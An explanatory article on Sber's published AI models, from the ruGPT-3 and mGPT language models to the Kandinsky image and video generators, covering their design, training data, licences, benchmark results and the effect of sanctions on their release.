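# German Gref, Sber's Kandinsky models and the release of open Russian AI models

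## Sber, Gref and the ruGPT-3 language models

Sber, whose legal name is still Sberbank, is Russia's largest bank and is majority-owned by the state. German Gref (also spelled Herman in English-language papers), a former economy minister, has run it since 2007. Since 2020 Sber has also trained AI models and published many of them for anyone to download. It began with the ruGPT-3 language models, then released the Kandinsky image and video models. In July 2026 it released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, the newest flagship model behind its GigaChat chatbot, as Mitchell reported in *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI* (2026).

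By 2016 Gref was already presenting technology as an economic necessity for Russia. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, the economist Kiselev (2026) quotes him that year describing the digital economy as a possible way for Russia to stop relying on oil and gas. At the 2016 St Petersburg economic forum, Sber held a panel called "Technology Is a Ticket to Tomorrow. Adapt or Die", with speakers from Boeing, McKinsey and the Russian internet company Yandex. Kiselev, who helped to organise the session, now thinks its title looks like a bad joke. He describes GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, above all the state sector, but gives no figures on its use.

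In 2019 Sberbank switched on Christofari, a supercomputer with 1,200 Nvidia V100 processors that was then the fastest in Russia. Vladimir Putin spoke at AI Journey, the bank's annual AI conference, on 4 December 2020, according to the American research organisation CNA (2020).

### What an outsider can do with a published model

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size, and it determines what equipment the model needs. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 760 million parameters takes up about 1.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary graphics card. A model with 13 billion takes up about 26 gigabytes, which is too large for most such cards.

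If the developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, outsiders can only send text in and get text back, at the developer's price and for as long as the developer allows it. If the weights are open, anyone may download them and run the model offline, train it further on other texts (fine-tuning), compress it or examine its inner workings, and the developer cannot take the copy back. But outsiders also need the training data to check what the model learned from, and both the data and the training code to retrain it from scratch. "Open source" in the strict sense requires the code and at least a thorough account of the data. Sber usually applies the phrase to models with open weights, regardless of what else is released.

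Sber released the ruGPT-3 models under the MIT licence, which permits use, modification and resale as long as the copyright notice and licence text stay attached. The licence does not limit the purpose or number of users, and it provides no warranty. A start-up may therefore sell a product built on one of these models without paying or notifying Sber.

### How ruGPT-3 works

GPT-3, a language model presented by the American company OpenAI in 2020, was trained overwhelmingly on English. Sber's engineers wrote that only English speakers could appreciate it and that they had "decided to correct this annoying oversight". Sberbank's announcement, *Sber has released the Russian-language model GPT-3 Large with 760 million parameters*, describes a Russian counterpart with the same design.

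Given a stretch of text, a model of this type computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which has 50,000 entries in ruGPT-3. To write, a program picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Training applies the same computation to text that people have already written, and adjusts the weights at each position to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Dialogue, translation and question answering can all be handled the same way, because the reply or answer is a continuation of the text before it.

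The standard measure of success is perplexity. For a test text of N tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each actual token. Lower is better. The 760-million-parameter ruGPT-3 reached 13.6 on its test set, so on average it was about as uncertain as someone choosing blindly among 13.6 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity favors plausible continuations, which may be false. The model's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *Russian GPT-3 models* reproduces, includes an unintended example. Given the Russian for "Alexander Sergeyevich Pushkin was born in", the model correctly continues with 1799, but then generates the claim that both of his parents were serfs. Pushkin came from the nobility.

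### Why English training makes Russian expensive

One problem with the original GPT-3 was that it was trained on little Russian text. Sberbank put the ratio of English to all other languages, including Russian, in OpenAI's corpus at 93 to 7. In Sberbank's own corpus, the ratio of Russian to other languages was about 9 to 1.

The other part lies in the vocabulary. GPT-3 and ruGPT-3 both use byte-level byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair in the training text until the vocabulary is full. In the usual encoding, a Latin letter takes one byte and a Cyrillic letter takes two. If the training text is mostly English, most merges form English words or parts of them, and few Russian tokens are longer than a letter. The table shows a simplified version of this effect for the sentence "Пушкин родился в Москве" ("Pushkin was born in Moscow").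 Real tokenizers join some letters and split others into bytes, so the exact token count varies.

| Vocabulary built from | Split | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly English text | П / у / ш / к / и / н / р / о / д / и / л / с / я / в / М / о / с / к / в / е | 20 |
| Mostly Russian text | Пушкин / родился / в / Москве | 4 |

Writing the sentence with five times as many tokens takes five times as many runs of the model, and costs five times as much where a service charges by the token. Models of this generation can also take in only 2,048 tokens at once, so a Russian document reaches the limit much sooner than an English one.

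Fine splitting also seems to hurt quality. *mGPT* (Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2022) compares five small test versions of a multilingual sister model that differed only in how they split the text. Perplexity, measured per character to keep the versions comparable, was 6.94 with byte-pair encoding and 9.47 with single characters. On exposure, *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models* (Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues at Meta, 2021) reports that a model trained on a broader mix of languages beat a GPT-3 of comparable size by 7.4 percentage points on multilingual commonsense questions, without any worked examples in the prompt. That figure covers many languages, not Russian alone, but it also suggests that exposure matters.

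### Data, sizes and test results

Published descriptions of ruGPT-3's training data differ. Sberbank's announcement describes a corpus of over 600 gigabytes, consisting of Russian literature, Russian and English Wikipedia, news and question-and-answer sites, public sections of the Pikabu forum, and program code from GitHub and Stack Overflow. The later paper *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov et al., 2023) gives 450 gigabytes, lists Wikipedia, news, books and a filtered web crawl, and does not mention code. Cleaning may explain the difference in volume. Outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy from the public repository, which offers the weights and training scripts but, at only 383 kilobytes, does not contain the corpus. Sberbank thus released more than the weights, but not enough for ruGPT-3 to be open source in the strict sense.

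Sber published ruGPT-3 in four sizes. The first three are under the MIT licence, and the code in the repository is under Apache 2.0, which is similarly permissive.

| Model | Parameters | V100 processors and days of training | Test perplexity | Russian SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 125 million | 32 for 7 days | – | 43.8 |
| Medium | 355 million | 64 for 16 days | 17.4 | 46.8 |
| Large | 760 million | 128 for 16 days | 13.6 | 50.5 |
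| XL | 1.3 billion | 256 for 10 days | 12.05 | – |

The published list stops at XL. The first ruGPT with 13 billion parameters that outsiders could download was ruGPT-3.5, in 2023.

Russian SuperGLUE, the benchmark in the last column, is a set of nine tasks on reading comprehension, inference and common sense, scored out of 100. People score 81.1, and Sber's own FRED-T5-XL, a model of a different design with 1.74 billion parameters, scored 75.2. The comparison is not quite fair to ruGPT-3, because Zmitrovich and colleagues fine-tuned FRED-T5-XL on the tasks, whereas ruGPT-3 was tested without fine-tuning. Its test inserted each possible answer into a sentence and counted the answer that gave the lowest perplexity as the model's choice.

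On PARus, a test of choosing the likelier of two causes or effects, the three ruGPT-3 models got between 56 and 60 per cent right, where guessing would get 50. On textual entailment, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, the small and medium models scored at chance level and the large one reached 65.4 per cent. Size helped much less in judging whether a Russian sentence is acceptable, where accuracy rose only from 53.9 to 56.8 per cent, against 84.1 for people. When Zmitrovich and colleagues read the output by hand, they found that models fine-tuned on news summaries tended to copy parts of the article. They did not test for social bias because they lacked suitable Russian datasets, and they advise developers to run their own safety tests before using the models.

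In November 2021 Sber began using the 760-million-parameter version of ruGPT-3 in Joy and Athena, two of the three characters of its Salute voice assistant, according to *Sber Switches Salute Voice Assistants to Russian GPT-3 Model* (2021). Sber had combined an earlier text generator in the same role with fixed answers to the most sensitive questions and a separate model for dodging provocations.

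Sberbank said it hoped that publishing the models would spur the work of Russian researchers and developers, and some did build on them. One hobbyist, writing in prog.world's *DialoGPT in Russian*, worked nights for a couple of months to prepare 32 gigabytes of text and retrained the medium model to hold conversations. Another developer, evilfreelancer, in *ruGPT-3 XL 8k*, adapted the largest version to take in longer texts. Both projects required the model weights, so access through a website would not have been enough.

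### mGPT, sanctions and a change of name

mGPT, the multilingual counterpart to ruGPT-3, appeared in April 2022. It covers 61 languages, including Tatar, Bashkir, Chuvash, Yakut, Tuvan, Buryat and Kalmyk, which few developers had included in their language models. Sber trained it on 600 gigabytes of Wikipedia and web text. It released a version with 1.3 billion parameters and later one with 13 billion, both under the MIT licence.

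Shliazhko and colleagues compared mGPT with XGLM, Meta's multilingual model. Without worked examples, mGPT scored 56.2 per cent on a pronoun-resolution test, against 54.2 for a larger XGLM with 1.7 billion parameters. The two tied on cause and effect, and mGPT scored lower on inference, at 40.6 against 42.6. It did no better than chance at detecting hate speech. In next-token prediction, its perplexity was lower (better) on average for languages in non-Latin scripts than for those in Latin script. However, perplexity was measured per token, and tokens are easier to guess when a vocabulary splits words into many small pieces, so the figures do not show that the model handles those languages better.

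On 6 April 2022 the US Treasury imposed full blocking sanctions on Sberbank, barring Americans from doing business with it, Game World Observer reported. By 16 April GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where most developers publish code, had removed the accounts of Sberbank Technology and Sberbank AI Lab and suspended dozens of individuals who worked or had worked for sanctioned companies, according to Vumetric's *GitHub suspends accounts of Russian devs at sanctioned companies* (2022). The suspensions also removed those individuals' comments and code contributions from other people's projects. GitHub restored the missing contributions within days, as the developer Squires noted in *github suspending russian accounts* (2022) on 21 April.

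ruGPT-3 seems to have escaped. It sat under a separate account, sberbank-ai, which is not among the examples of blocked addresses in GizChina's *GitHub Accounts in Russia Blocked*. The repository is still online, but its owner now goes by "ai-forever", gives Armenia as its location and describes itself as a non-profit organisation with members from all over the world. The old name survives in the installation instructions. Sanctions are the obvious explanation for the change, though this is an inference from the circumstances. By May 2023 the smallest ruGPT-3 was on offer under the new name in Microsoft's own model catalogue, as Azure AI's *ai-forever-rugpt3small-based-on-gpt2* shows, by way of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

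### ruGPT-3.5 and the promise of April 2023

On 24 April 2023 Sber announced GigaChat, a rival to ChatGPT, and opened it to a small group of testers, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Sberbank Launches Own Version of ChatGPT* (2023). Gref praised the chatbot's "open architecture", according to Russian Search News. Sber planned to open only one component, the 13-billion-parameter language model ruGPT-3.5, which it promised to publish to "accelerate the development of the open-source community" and of AI technology, www1.ru reported.

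Sber kept the promise within three months. The file history of ai-forever's *ruGPT-3.5-13B* (2023) on Hugging Face dates the model's upload to 2 May, but a developer can upload files long before making them public. On 21 July a user outside the company set up a repository for a compressed version, Gaivoronsky's *ruGPT-3.5-13B-8bit* (2023), so the original was available by then. The original's licence is again MIT, and prog.world's *Sber opened access to the ruGPT-3.5 model* pointed out that developers could use the model in commercial products.

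This model took far more training than the earlier ones. MERA's *ruGPT-3.5 13B* (2024), an entry in a Russian benchmark for language models, describes two stages. Sber first trained the model on 300 gigabytes of books, scientific articles and social-media text, which took about 45 days on 512 V100 processors. It then trained the model for about 20 days on 200 newer A100s with roughly another 100 gigabytes, mainly code and legal documents. The first stage alone used about eleven times as much processor time as the 760-million-parameter ruGPT-3.

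Yandex had already released a larger open Russian model, with 100 billion parameters, in June 2022, as Silicon Republic's *Russia’s Yandex gives public access to GPT-like large language model* (2022) reported.

ruGPT-3.5 was also not GigaChat. Sber used it as the starting point for the first version of the chatbot, and what it published was the starting point, a model that continues text and has not yet learned to follow instructions. The MERA results of January 2024 make the difference visible. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and logic the model got 25.8 per cent right and on a broad test of school and university subjects 24.6 per cent, which with four options to choose from is what guessing would yield. Its overall score was 0.208 out of 1, on a submission that lacked some of the required tasks. A developer who wanted a working assistant from these weights still had to collect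 instructions and sample answers in Russian and do the further training alone.

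## How Kandinsky 2 and 3 turn text into images

In November 2021 Sber published its first image generator, ruDALL-E, a Russian counterpart to DALL-E, which OpenAI had presented that January without releasing it. An autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and restores them, converts each training picture into a 32-by-32 grid of tokens, each drawn from a set of 8,192. Given a caption, ruDALL-E predicts the 1,024 picture tokens one after another, as ruGPT-3 does with text. The autoencoder then turns the grid back into pixels, a separate model ranks the resulting images, and another enlarges them.

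The name Kandinsky first belonged to the larger of two ruDALL-E models. According to Sber AI's *ruDALL-E Malevich (XL)*, the team named the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the abstract painter Kazimir Malevich and the 12-billion-parameter model after another abstract painter, Wassily Kandinsky. In a later timeline, Dimitrov (2024), a researcher at Sber AI, calls this generation "Malevich/Kandinsky 1.0". Training the larger model took 20,352 V100 GPU-days, about ten times as many as training the 760-million-parameter ruGPT-3.

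Outsiders could download only the smaller model, ai-forever's *rudalle-Malevich* (2021), whose repository history begins on 2 November 2021. The code repository, ai-forever's *ruDALL-E*, still lists the 12-billion-parameter model as coming "soon", years after the last change to the code. In an interview for Serokell's *How Sber Built ruDALL-E*, Sber's Sergei Markov said the release should stimulate "further openness and progress of such models".

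### Diffusion in a compressed space

Image generators that predicted tokens in sequence often produced pictures with visible faults in their content. With Kandinsky 2.0 in 2022, Sber switched to diffusion, which works on the whole picture at once.

To train a diffusion model, engineers take a picture z₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

z_t = √a_t · z₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises, so z_t ranges from an almost clean picture to almost pure noise. The network receives z_t, the step number and the caption, and estimates ε. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes part of it, and the process repeats, usually several dozen times.

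The prompt steers the process through a method called guidance. At each step, the program runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. More guidance makes the picture match the prompt more closely but reduces variety.

Running a large network dozens of times on full-size pictures takes a lot of computation. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. Sber's autoencoder reduces it to a grid of 32 by 32 points with four numbers each, or 4,096 in all, and the diffusion takes place on that grid. This method is called latent diffusion, and the team chose it mainly because it takes less computation to train.

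### A Russian prompt's path through Kandinsky 2.1

*Kandinsky* (Razzhigaev, Shakhmatov et al., 2023) describes the model that Sber put online as Kandinsky 2.1. A user might type "корги скользит по волне" ("a corgi gliding on the wave").

Two text encoders first turn the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. One is the text half of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures with mostly English captions to give each picture and its caption similar embeddings. The other builds on XLM-R, which Meta trained on text in about 100 languages, including Russian.

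Next, the image prior predicts an embedding that a picture of the surfing corgi might have. Even in CLIP, the embedding of a caption differs from that of a matching photograph, because the photograph also has a background, lighting and a camera angle that the caption leaves out. The prior is itself a small diffusion model that starts with random numbers and removes noise from them step by step, guided by the text.

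The denoising network, a U-Net, then cleans up a noisy grid. It shrinks its input in stages and enlarges it again, so it can work on both the overall layout and the details. At every denoising step, it receives the predicted image embedding and the text embeddings. Finally, the decoder half of the autoencoder, which Sber calls MoVQ, turns the clean grid into pixels.

| Part | Parameters | Trained by |
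|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 340 million | OpenAI |
| XLM-R text encoder | 560 million | Meta |
| Image prior | 1 billion | Sber |
| CLIP image encoder | 427 million | OpenAI |
| Denoising U-Net | 1.22 billion | Sber |
| MoVQ autoencoder | 67 million | Sber |

These figures add up to 3.6 billion, though Razzhigaev and colleagues put the total at 3.3 billion. The model uses the CLIP image encoder only when the user supplies a picture. Because the U-Net accepts any image embedding, a program can skip the prior and feed in the embedding of an existing photograph to get variations on it. It can also feed in a weighted mix of two embeddings to blend two pictures.

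### What the prior adds, and how Kandinsky scored in 2023

The usual measure of image quality at the time was FID, the Fréchet inception distance. An image-recognition network converts every picture in a large set of generated ones and a large set of real ones into a list of numbers. FID compares the averages μ and covariance matrices Σ of the two sets, where r stands for real and g for generated:

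FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The first term grows if the generated pictures differ from real ones on average, and the second grows if they vary too little or in the wrong ways. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics agree exactly. FID does not measure whether a picture fits its prompt, so the team also used the CLIP score, which is the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the prompt and the picture. A higher CLIP score is better.

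Razzhigaev and colleagues tried several priors on COCO-30K, a standard test based on everyday photographs with English captions.

| Prior | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None (text embeddings used directly) | 25.92 | 0.256 |
| Linear (a single layer) | 8.03 | 0.261 |
| Residual (18 blocks) | 8.61 | 0.249 |
| Diffusion | 9.86 | 0.287 |

Without a prior, the pictures were much further from real ones. The simplest prior, a linear one, had the best FID, which suggests that CLIP's text and image embeddings are related almost linearly. To test this, the team trained a linear prior on only 500 cat pictures, and it still worked for the prompt "astronaut riding a horse". The diffusion prior matched prompts best and also did best with human judges.

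The paper's headline FID of 8.03 therefore comes from a version that people liked less. That score beat Stable Diffusion 2.1, the best-known open rival (8.59), and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 (10.39), but was worse than those of two closed models, Google's Imagen (7.27) and Nvidia's eDiff-I (6.95). With the diffusion prior, Kandinsky would have scored worse than Stable Diffusion 2.1. The claim to the best open score also depends on which result is used for IF, another open model. The team measured 15.10, whereas IF's developers had reported 7.19, which would have beaten Kandinsky.

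These results are from 2023, and the team soon abandoned FID. Arkhipkin, Vasilev and colleagues (2024) explain in *Kandinsky 3* that once pictures are good, FID no longer tracks improvements that people can see.

### Kandinsky 3.0 drops the prior

Kandinsky 2.2 followed later in 2023, and Kandinsky 3.0, which dropped the prior, came out on 22 November. Arkhipkin, Filatov and colleagues wanted a simpler model that understood prompts better (*Kandinsky 3.0 Technical Report*, 2023). Their U-Net takes its embeddings directly from the encoder of Flan-UL2, a Google language model. Google had fine-tuned Flan-UL2 on many language tasks, and the team's experiments suggested that this fine-tuning also improves the images.

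The new text encoder has 8.6 billion parameters, compared with 0.62 billion in Kandinsky 2.2. The U-Net grew from 1.2 to 3 billion and the image decoder from 0.08 to 0.27 billion, bringing the whole model to 11.9 billion. This makes it nearly as large as ruGPT-3.5 and too large for most ordinary graphics cards.

The team settled on the new U-Net after about 500 experiments. Its blocks reduce the number of channels before the operations that need the most computation and increase it again afterwards, which allowed twice as many convolutional layers with about the same number of parameters. At high resolution, the U-Net relies on convolutional layers, which relate each point to its neighbours. It uses attention layers, which relate every point to every other, only where the grid is small, because the computation they need rises with the square of the number of points.

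To compare the result with other models, the team compiled 2,100 prompts in 21 categories. A panel of 28 people first helped to choose the best of several versions of Kandinsky 3.0. Then 12 people compared that version with Kandinsky 2.2, the open model SDXL and OpenAI's DALL-E 3. A chatbot showed them two pictures for the same prompt, and they chose which fitted the prompt better and which looked better. They cast about 30,000 votes in each comparison. The team concluded that Kandinsky 3.0 beat both Kandinsky 2.2 and SDXL on both measures, SDXL by a significant margin. The team did not mention DALL-E 3 in its conclusion. Despite their number, the votes reflect the taste of only 12 people on prompts that Sber chose.

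### Version 3.1 and the four-step model

Each denoising step is a full run of the U-Net, so the surest way to speed up a diffusion model is to take fewer steps. In 2024, Sber used adversarial distillation for Kandinsky 3.1, in which a copy of the model learns to produce in four steps what the original produces in many. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the copy's output from real training pictures, while the copy learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. Sber built the discriminator from the frozen first half of Kandinsky's own U-Net and added small trainable layers. The copy improved faster than the discriminator, so the team set the discriminator's learning rate 100 times higher. The training set was 100,000 attractive pictures that the team had picked by hand.

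Sber's technical report gives a speed-up of about 20 times, while its October 2024 paper gives three times. Some of the work, such as encoding the prompt and decoding the picture, takes the same time regardless of the number of steps, so generating a whole picture speeds up less than denoising alone. That might explain the difference, but three times is the safer figure.

The technical report's conclusion also claims no loss of quality. In the comparison Arkhipkin and colleagues published in 2024, people found the fast model's pictures more attractive but judged that they followed the prompt less closely. The team therefore also used the fast model to refine the full model's pictures. The full model draws the picture, a program adds some noise back, and the fast model removes the noise in two steps. The result looked better than the full model's own output and followed the prompt about as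 closely.

Kandinsky 3.1 can also use a language model to expand a short prompt before generating the image. Sber instructs the language model to write the best prompt in English, so a Russian request may reach the image model in English.

### Russian subjects and the Mironov complaint

On 26 April 2023 Sergei Mironov, leader of the party A Just Russia – For Truth, said he had asked the prosecutor general to investigate Sberbank and check whether Kandinsky 2.1's pictures were lawful. He complained that the model could not draw the Russian flag, that the prompt "I love Donbas" produced the colours of the Ukrainian flag, and that "I am a Z-patriot", a phrase supporting the war, produced a zombie-like creature. Trevelyan, who reported the complaint for Reuters in *Zombie alert* (2023), tried the last prompt and got four young people with bared teeth and an inaccurate Russian flag. Reuters asked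 Sberbank for comment, but the report contains no reply.

A general difficulty with drawing flags explains Kandinsky's errors better than Mironov's suspicion that the model relied on designs by "unfriendly states" waging a mental war on Russia. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found that Kandinsky also got the French and Italian flags wrong, and noted that Midjourney, an American rival, has the same trouble with flags of more than two colours. The filtering did change that day, but the flags that the model itself drew remained wrong. Requests for a naked Putin, which the tool had previously fulfilled, first returned a correct Russian flag and, about 20 minutes later, flowery meadows.

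Arkhipkin and colleagues report that almost none of the pictures Sber's engineers had collected from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, were related to Russian culture. So for Kandinsky 3.0, the engineers added 200,000 captioned pictures of Soviet and Russian cartoons, famous people and places.

*RusCode* (Vasilev, Agafonova and colleagues, 2025) tests such knowledge with 1,250 prompts in 19 categories, from folk crafts to Soviet cars. The researchers showed 48 people pairs of pictures without naming the models and asked which picture fitted the description better. Kandinsky 3.1 and Yandex's model, YandexART 2, clearly beat Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL-E 3. Most of the researchers work for Sber. Each participant saw only about 125 pairs, so the study collected some 6,000 judgements for 7,500 possible pairs. That is enough for an overall ranking, but not many for comparing the models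 within a single category. The study also counted refusals as failures, such as when YandexART 2 refused to draw a monument to the heroes of Stalingrad or Mikhail Gorbachev in a hat.

The automatic CLIP score ranked the models differently, with Midjourney first and YandexART 2 last. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that CLIP represents Russian culture too poorly to rank them reliably. A small trial from outside Sber also suggests that a foreign model can fail on the Russian language, before cultural knowledge matters. In *Why Putin’s Faith in Russia’s ‘Homegrown Midjourney’ Is Misplaced*, Dubow (2023) found that Midjourney treated Russian prompts as noise, apart from a few basic words. The prompt "Евромайдан" (Euromaidan, the Ukrainian protests of 2013–14) produced cottages and jungle temples.

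### Releases, licences and foreign parts

Mironov was right that Kandinsky relied on foreign work, though anyone could download that work. By the paper's figures, OpenAI and Meta had trained more than a third of the parameters in Kandinsky 2.1. The foreign share rose to 72 per cent in Kandinsky 3.0 because of the Google encoder. Sber kept the foreign encoders frozen and trained the rest itself.

| Version | Published weights | Licence | Foreign models used |
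|---|---|---|---|
| ruDALL-E (2021) | 1.3-billion-parameter Malevich | Apache 2.0 | Real-ESRGAN (enlarges pictures) |
| Kandinsky 2.1 (2023) | Prior, U-Net and autoencoder | Apache 2.0 | CLIP, XLM-R |
| Kandinsky 3.0 (2023) | Base model; inpainting model, which fills in erased areas | Apache 2.0 | Flan-UL2 |
| Kandinsky 3.1 (2024) | Four-step model, new inpainting model, enlarger, two add-ons for steering with a picture | Permissive | Flan-UL2, CLIP, Intel's neural-chat-7b |

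Unlike the MIT licence, Apache 2.0 expressly grants patent rights. The name of Kandinsky 3.0's licence comes from a third-party catalogue, PromptLayer's *kandinsky-3*, because Sber's own paper mentions only a "permissive license". The list of Kandinsky 3.1 components comes from the model's documentation, ai-forever's *Kandinsky-3*. Intel's model, which expands the prompts, is a modified version of Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral.

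TechPlugged's *Sber presents a new version of Kandinsky* reports that a limited group of artists, designers and bloggers had access to Kandinsky 3.1 first.

The code came out with the weights, but the training data is only partly public. It included the open collections LAION-5B and COYO-700M and about 150 million captioned pictures from Sber's internal collection, which was not part of the release. As with ruGPT-3, outsiders therefore cannot retrain the model from scratch.

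## Kandinsky 5 and 6: which weights were published

Sber built its first video generators on top of Kandinsky 3.0. Kandinsky Video 1.0, from November 2023, generated a few keyframes and filled in the frames between them. Ecosyste.ms' *KandinskyVideo* lists the repository for the 2024 update under the Apache 2.0 licence. Kandinsky 4.0, from December 2024, was less open. Sber published a faster, distilled version and a model that adds sound to a finished video, but in April 2026 the repository, *Kandinsky 4*, still listed the full text-to-video model as "Coming Soon".

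Sber released the code and weights for the whole Kandinsky 5.0 family in November 2025, including versions saved partway through training, which suit developers who want to continue the training themselves. The technical report *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) describes three groups of models. Image Lite, with 6 billion parameters, generates and edits pictures. Video Lite, with 2 billion, and Video Pro, with 19 billion, turn a prompt or a starting picture into a clip of up to ten seconds. The licence is MIT, according to the cloud provider immers.cloud's *Kandinsky-5.0-T2V-Pro-sft-5s-Diffusers*. Sber did not release the training data with the weights. In mid-2026 the Hugging Face page of Kandinsky Lab, the Sber team behind the models, listed 63 models and no datasets.

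### Collecting and filtering the data

The image collection for Kandinsky 5.0 contains more than 500 million pictures from open datasets, such as LAION and COYO, and from large online image repositories. The video collection contains more than 250 million scenes. A program cut longer videos wherever the shot changed and kept scenes of 2 to 60 seconds.

Filters then removed pictures and scenes whose shorter side was under 256 pixels, near-duplicates, and anything with a watermark or a lot of text. For video, the engineers also compared successive frames, sampled twice a second, and dropped scenes in which almost nothing or almost everything changed. Other AI models wrote the captions.

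An editing model learns from pairs of pictures, each with an instruction for turning the first into the second. The engineers searched about 240 million pictures for similar ones, such as two shots of the same car. They discarded pairs that were almost identical or in which one picture was a crop of the other. A fine-tuned version of GLM 4.5, a Chinese model, then wrote the instructions, for example "Open the car's butterfly doors." This produced about 150 million pairs.

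### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

Kandinsky 5.0 uses a diffusion transformer, the type of network that had replaced the U-Net in Kandinsky 4.0. It divides the compressed picture or video into patches and uses attention to relate the patches to one another. Kandinsky 5.0 was also the first version to use flow matching, a variant of diffusion. Training mixes a clean picture z₀ with noise ε along a straight line, and the network estimates the direction of that line, v:

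z_t = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε,  v = ε − z₀

Generation follows the estimated direction back from t = 1, which is pure noise, to t = 0.

Pre-training starts with small still images because they take the least computation. Video Pro trained for 200,000 steps on still images, then 200,000 on mostly video material at low resolution, 45,000 at medium resolution and 32,500 at high resolution. In about a fifth of the examples in the video stages, the model received the first frame and had to continue from it, so one network learned to work from both text and images.

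For fine-tuning, the engineers wanted a small set of excellent examples. They started with 93,296 video scenes and about 10 million pictures that had passed automatic quality checks. Ordinary annotators screened these for faults, and people with a background in cinematography or visual arts then judged composition, lighting and colour. A strict selection left 2,833 scenes and 45,000 pictures, and a looser one left 12,461 scenes and 153,000 pictures.

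When the engineers fine-tuned the image model on the whole set at once, its pictures still did not look photographic, it followed prompts less well, and its lettering got worse. So they divided the set into nine themes, such as people, food and architecture, trained a separate copy of the model on each, and averaged the copies' weights. For video, the individual copies tended to overfit and produce visible faults, but the averaged model did not.

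Only the image model also went through reinforcement learning, in which a second model, the reward model, scores its output. People usually supply the ratings from which a reward model learns. Sber's engineers skipped that step and assumed that a real picture from the fine-tuning set is always better than one by the fine-tuned model, which in turn is better than one by the pre-trained model. The reward model sees two pictures and a caption, and its score R is the probability it gives to the answer "Yes" when asked whether the first picture is better. The image model then learns to minimise

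L = 1 − R(x_generated, x_real, y) + β · Σ‖v_RL − v_SFT‖²,

where y is the caption and β is 0.02. The last term penalises the model for moving too far from its fine-tuned version, which limits its ability to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The shortcut saves a great deal of annotation, but it treats every picture from an earlier stage as a bad one, however good it is. In effect, the reward favours resemblance to the photographs that Sber's experts had chosen.

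### Making video generation faster

Attention takes the largest share of the computation in video generation. A ten-second clip at 512 by 768 pixels becomes 61 compressed frames of 32 by 48 patches, or 93,696 patches in all. Relating each patch to every other takes almost 8.8 billion comparisons, and the network repeats them across many layers.

Most of these comparisons contribute little, and Sber's method, called NABLA, skips them. It groups neighbouring patches into blocks of 64, averages each block and compares the 1,464 averages, which takes about 2.1 million comparisons. It uses the results to pick the pairs of blocks that matter most for the clip, and computes full attention only for those. When NABLA leaves out 90 per cent of the pairs, training and generation run 2.7 times as fast, and Sber found no loss of quality in its tests.

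Distillation also greatly reduces computation. The full video models run the network 100 times per clip, because guidance requires two runs for each of 50 steps. A first round of distillation trains the model to produce the guided result in a single run, which cuts the total to 50. Another method reduces it to 16, and adversarial training similar to that used for Kandinsky 3.1 then restores some of the lost detail.

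The engineers measured the following times on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Output | Full version | Fast version | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Lite | Picture, 1024 × 1024 | 13 s | – | 17 GB |
| Video Lite | 5 seconds, 512 × 768 | 139 s | 35 s | 21 GB |
| Video Lite | 10 seconds, 512 × 768 | 224 s | 61 s | 21 GB |
| Video Pro | 5 seconds, 512 × 768 | 560 s | 123 s | 47 GB |
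| Video Pro | 10 seconds, 768 × 1280 | 3,218 s | 576 s | 68 GB |

Image Lite and Video Lite therefore fit on the most expensive consumer graphics cards, though these cards would be slower than an H100. Video Pro needs data-centre equipment, so its open weights are of limited use to anyone without it. The full version of Video Pro takes almost 54 minutes to make ten seconds of high-resolution video.

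*Kandinsky 5.0* claims in its introduction that distillation preserves visual quality, but its later evaluation of Video Lite found a "measurable but generally moderate drop", mainly in fine detail, consistency over time and handling of complicated prompts.

### How people rated Kandinsky 5.0

Sber's largest comparison was between Video Lite and OpenAI's Sora. Over 239 hours, 44 trained raters compared 1,002 pairs of videos. Five people rated each pair and gave about 13 answers each, for a total of about 65,000 judgements. The raters agreed with one another about 71 per cent of the time. Based on this and several simpler comparisons, the engineers claim superior video quality.

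In the simpler comparisons, the Kandinsky models were consistently weaker at following prompts. Raters preferred Video Lite to three versions of Wan, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for picture quality and motion, but Wan followed prompts better. Video Pro did better than Google's Veo 3 on picture quality and motion, but Veo 3 was far ahead in following prompts. The raters judged picture quality without seeing the prompt, so an attractive video of the wrong subject could still win on that measure.

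The results against Kandinsky 4.1, Sber's previous model, were similar. Raters preferred Video Lite's motion in 59 per cent of cases and Kandinsky 4.1's in 28 per cent, with the rest undecided. The two models tied on prompt following. Sber compared its still-image model, Image Lite, with Alibaba's Qwen-Image and with FLUX.1 [dev], from the German company Black Forest Labs. Image Lite did better on visual quality and was roughly level on prompt following. Sber ran all these comparisons itself.

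### Who made the parts

To run Video Lite in ComfyUI, a popular program for image and video models, a user has to download four files. Only the diffusion model comes from Sber.

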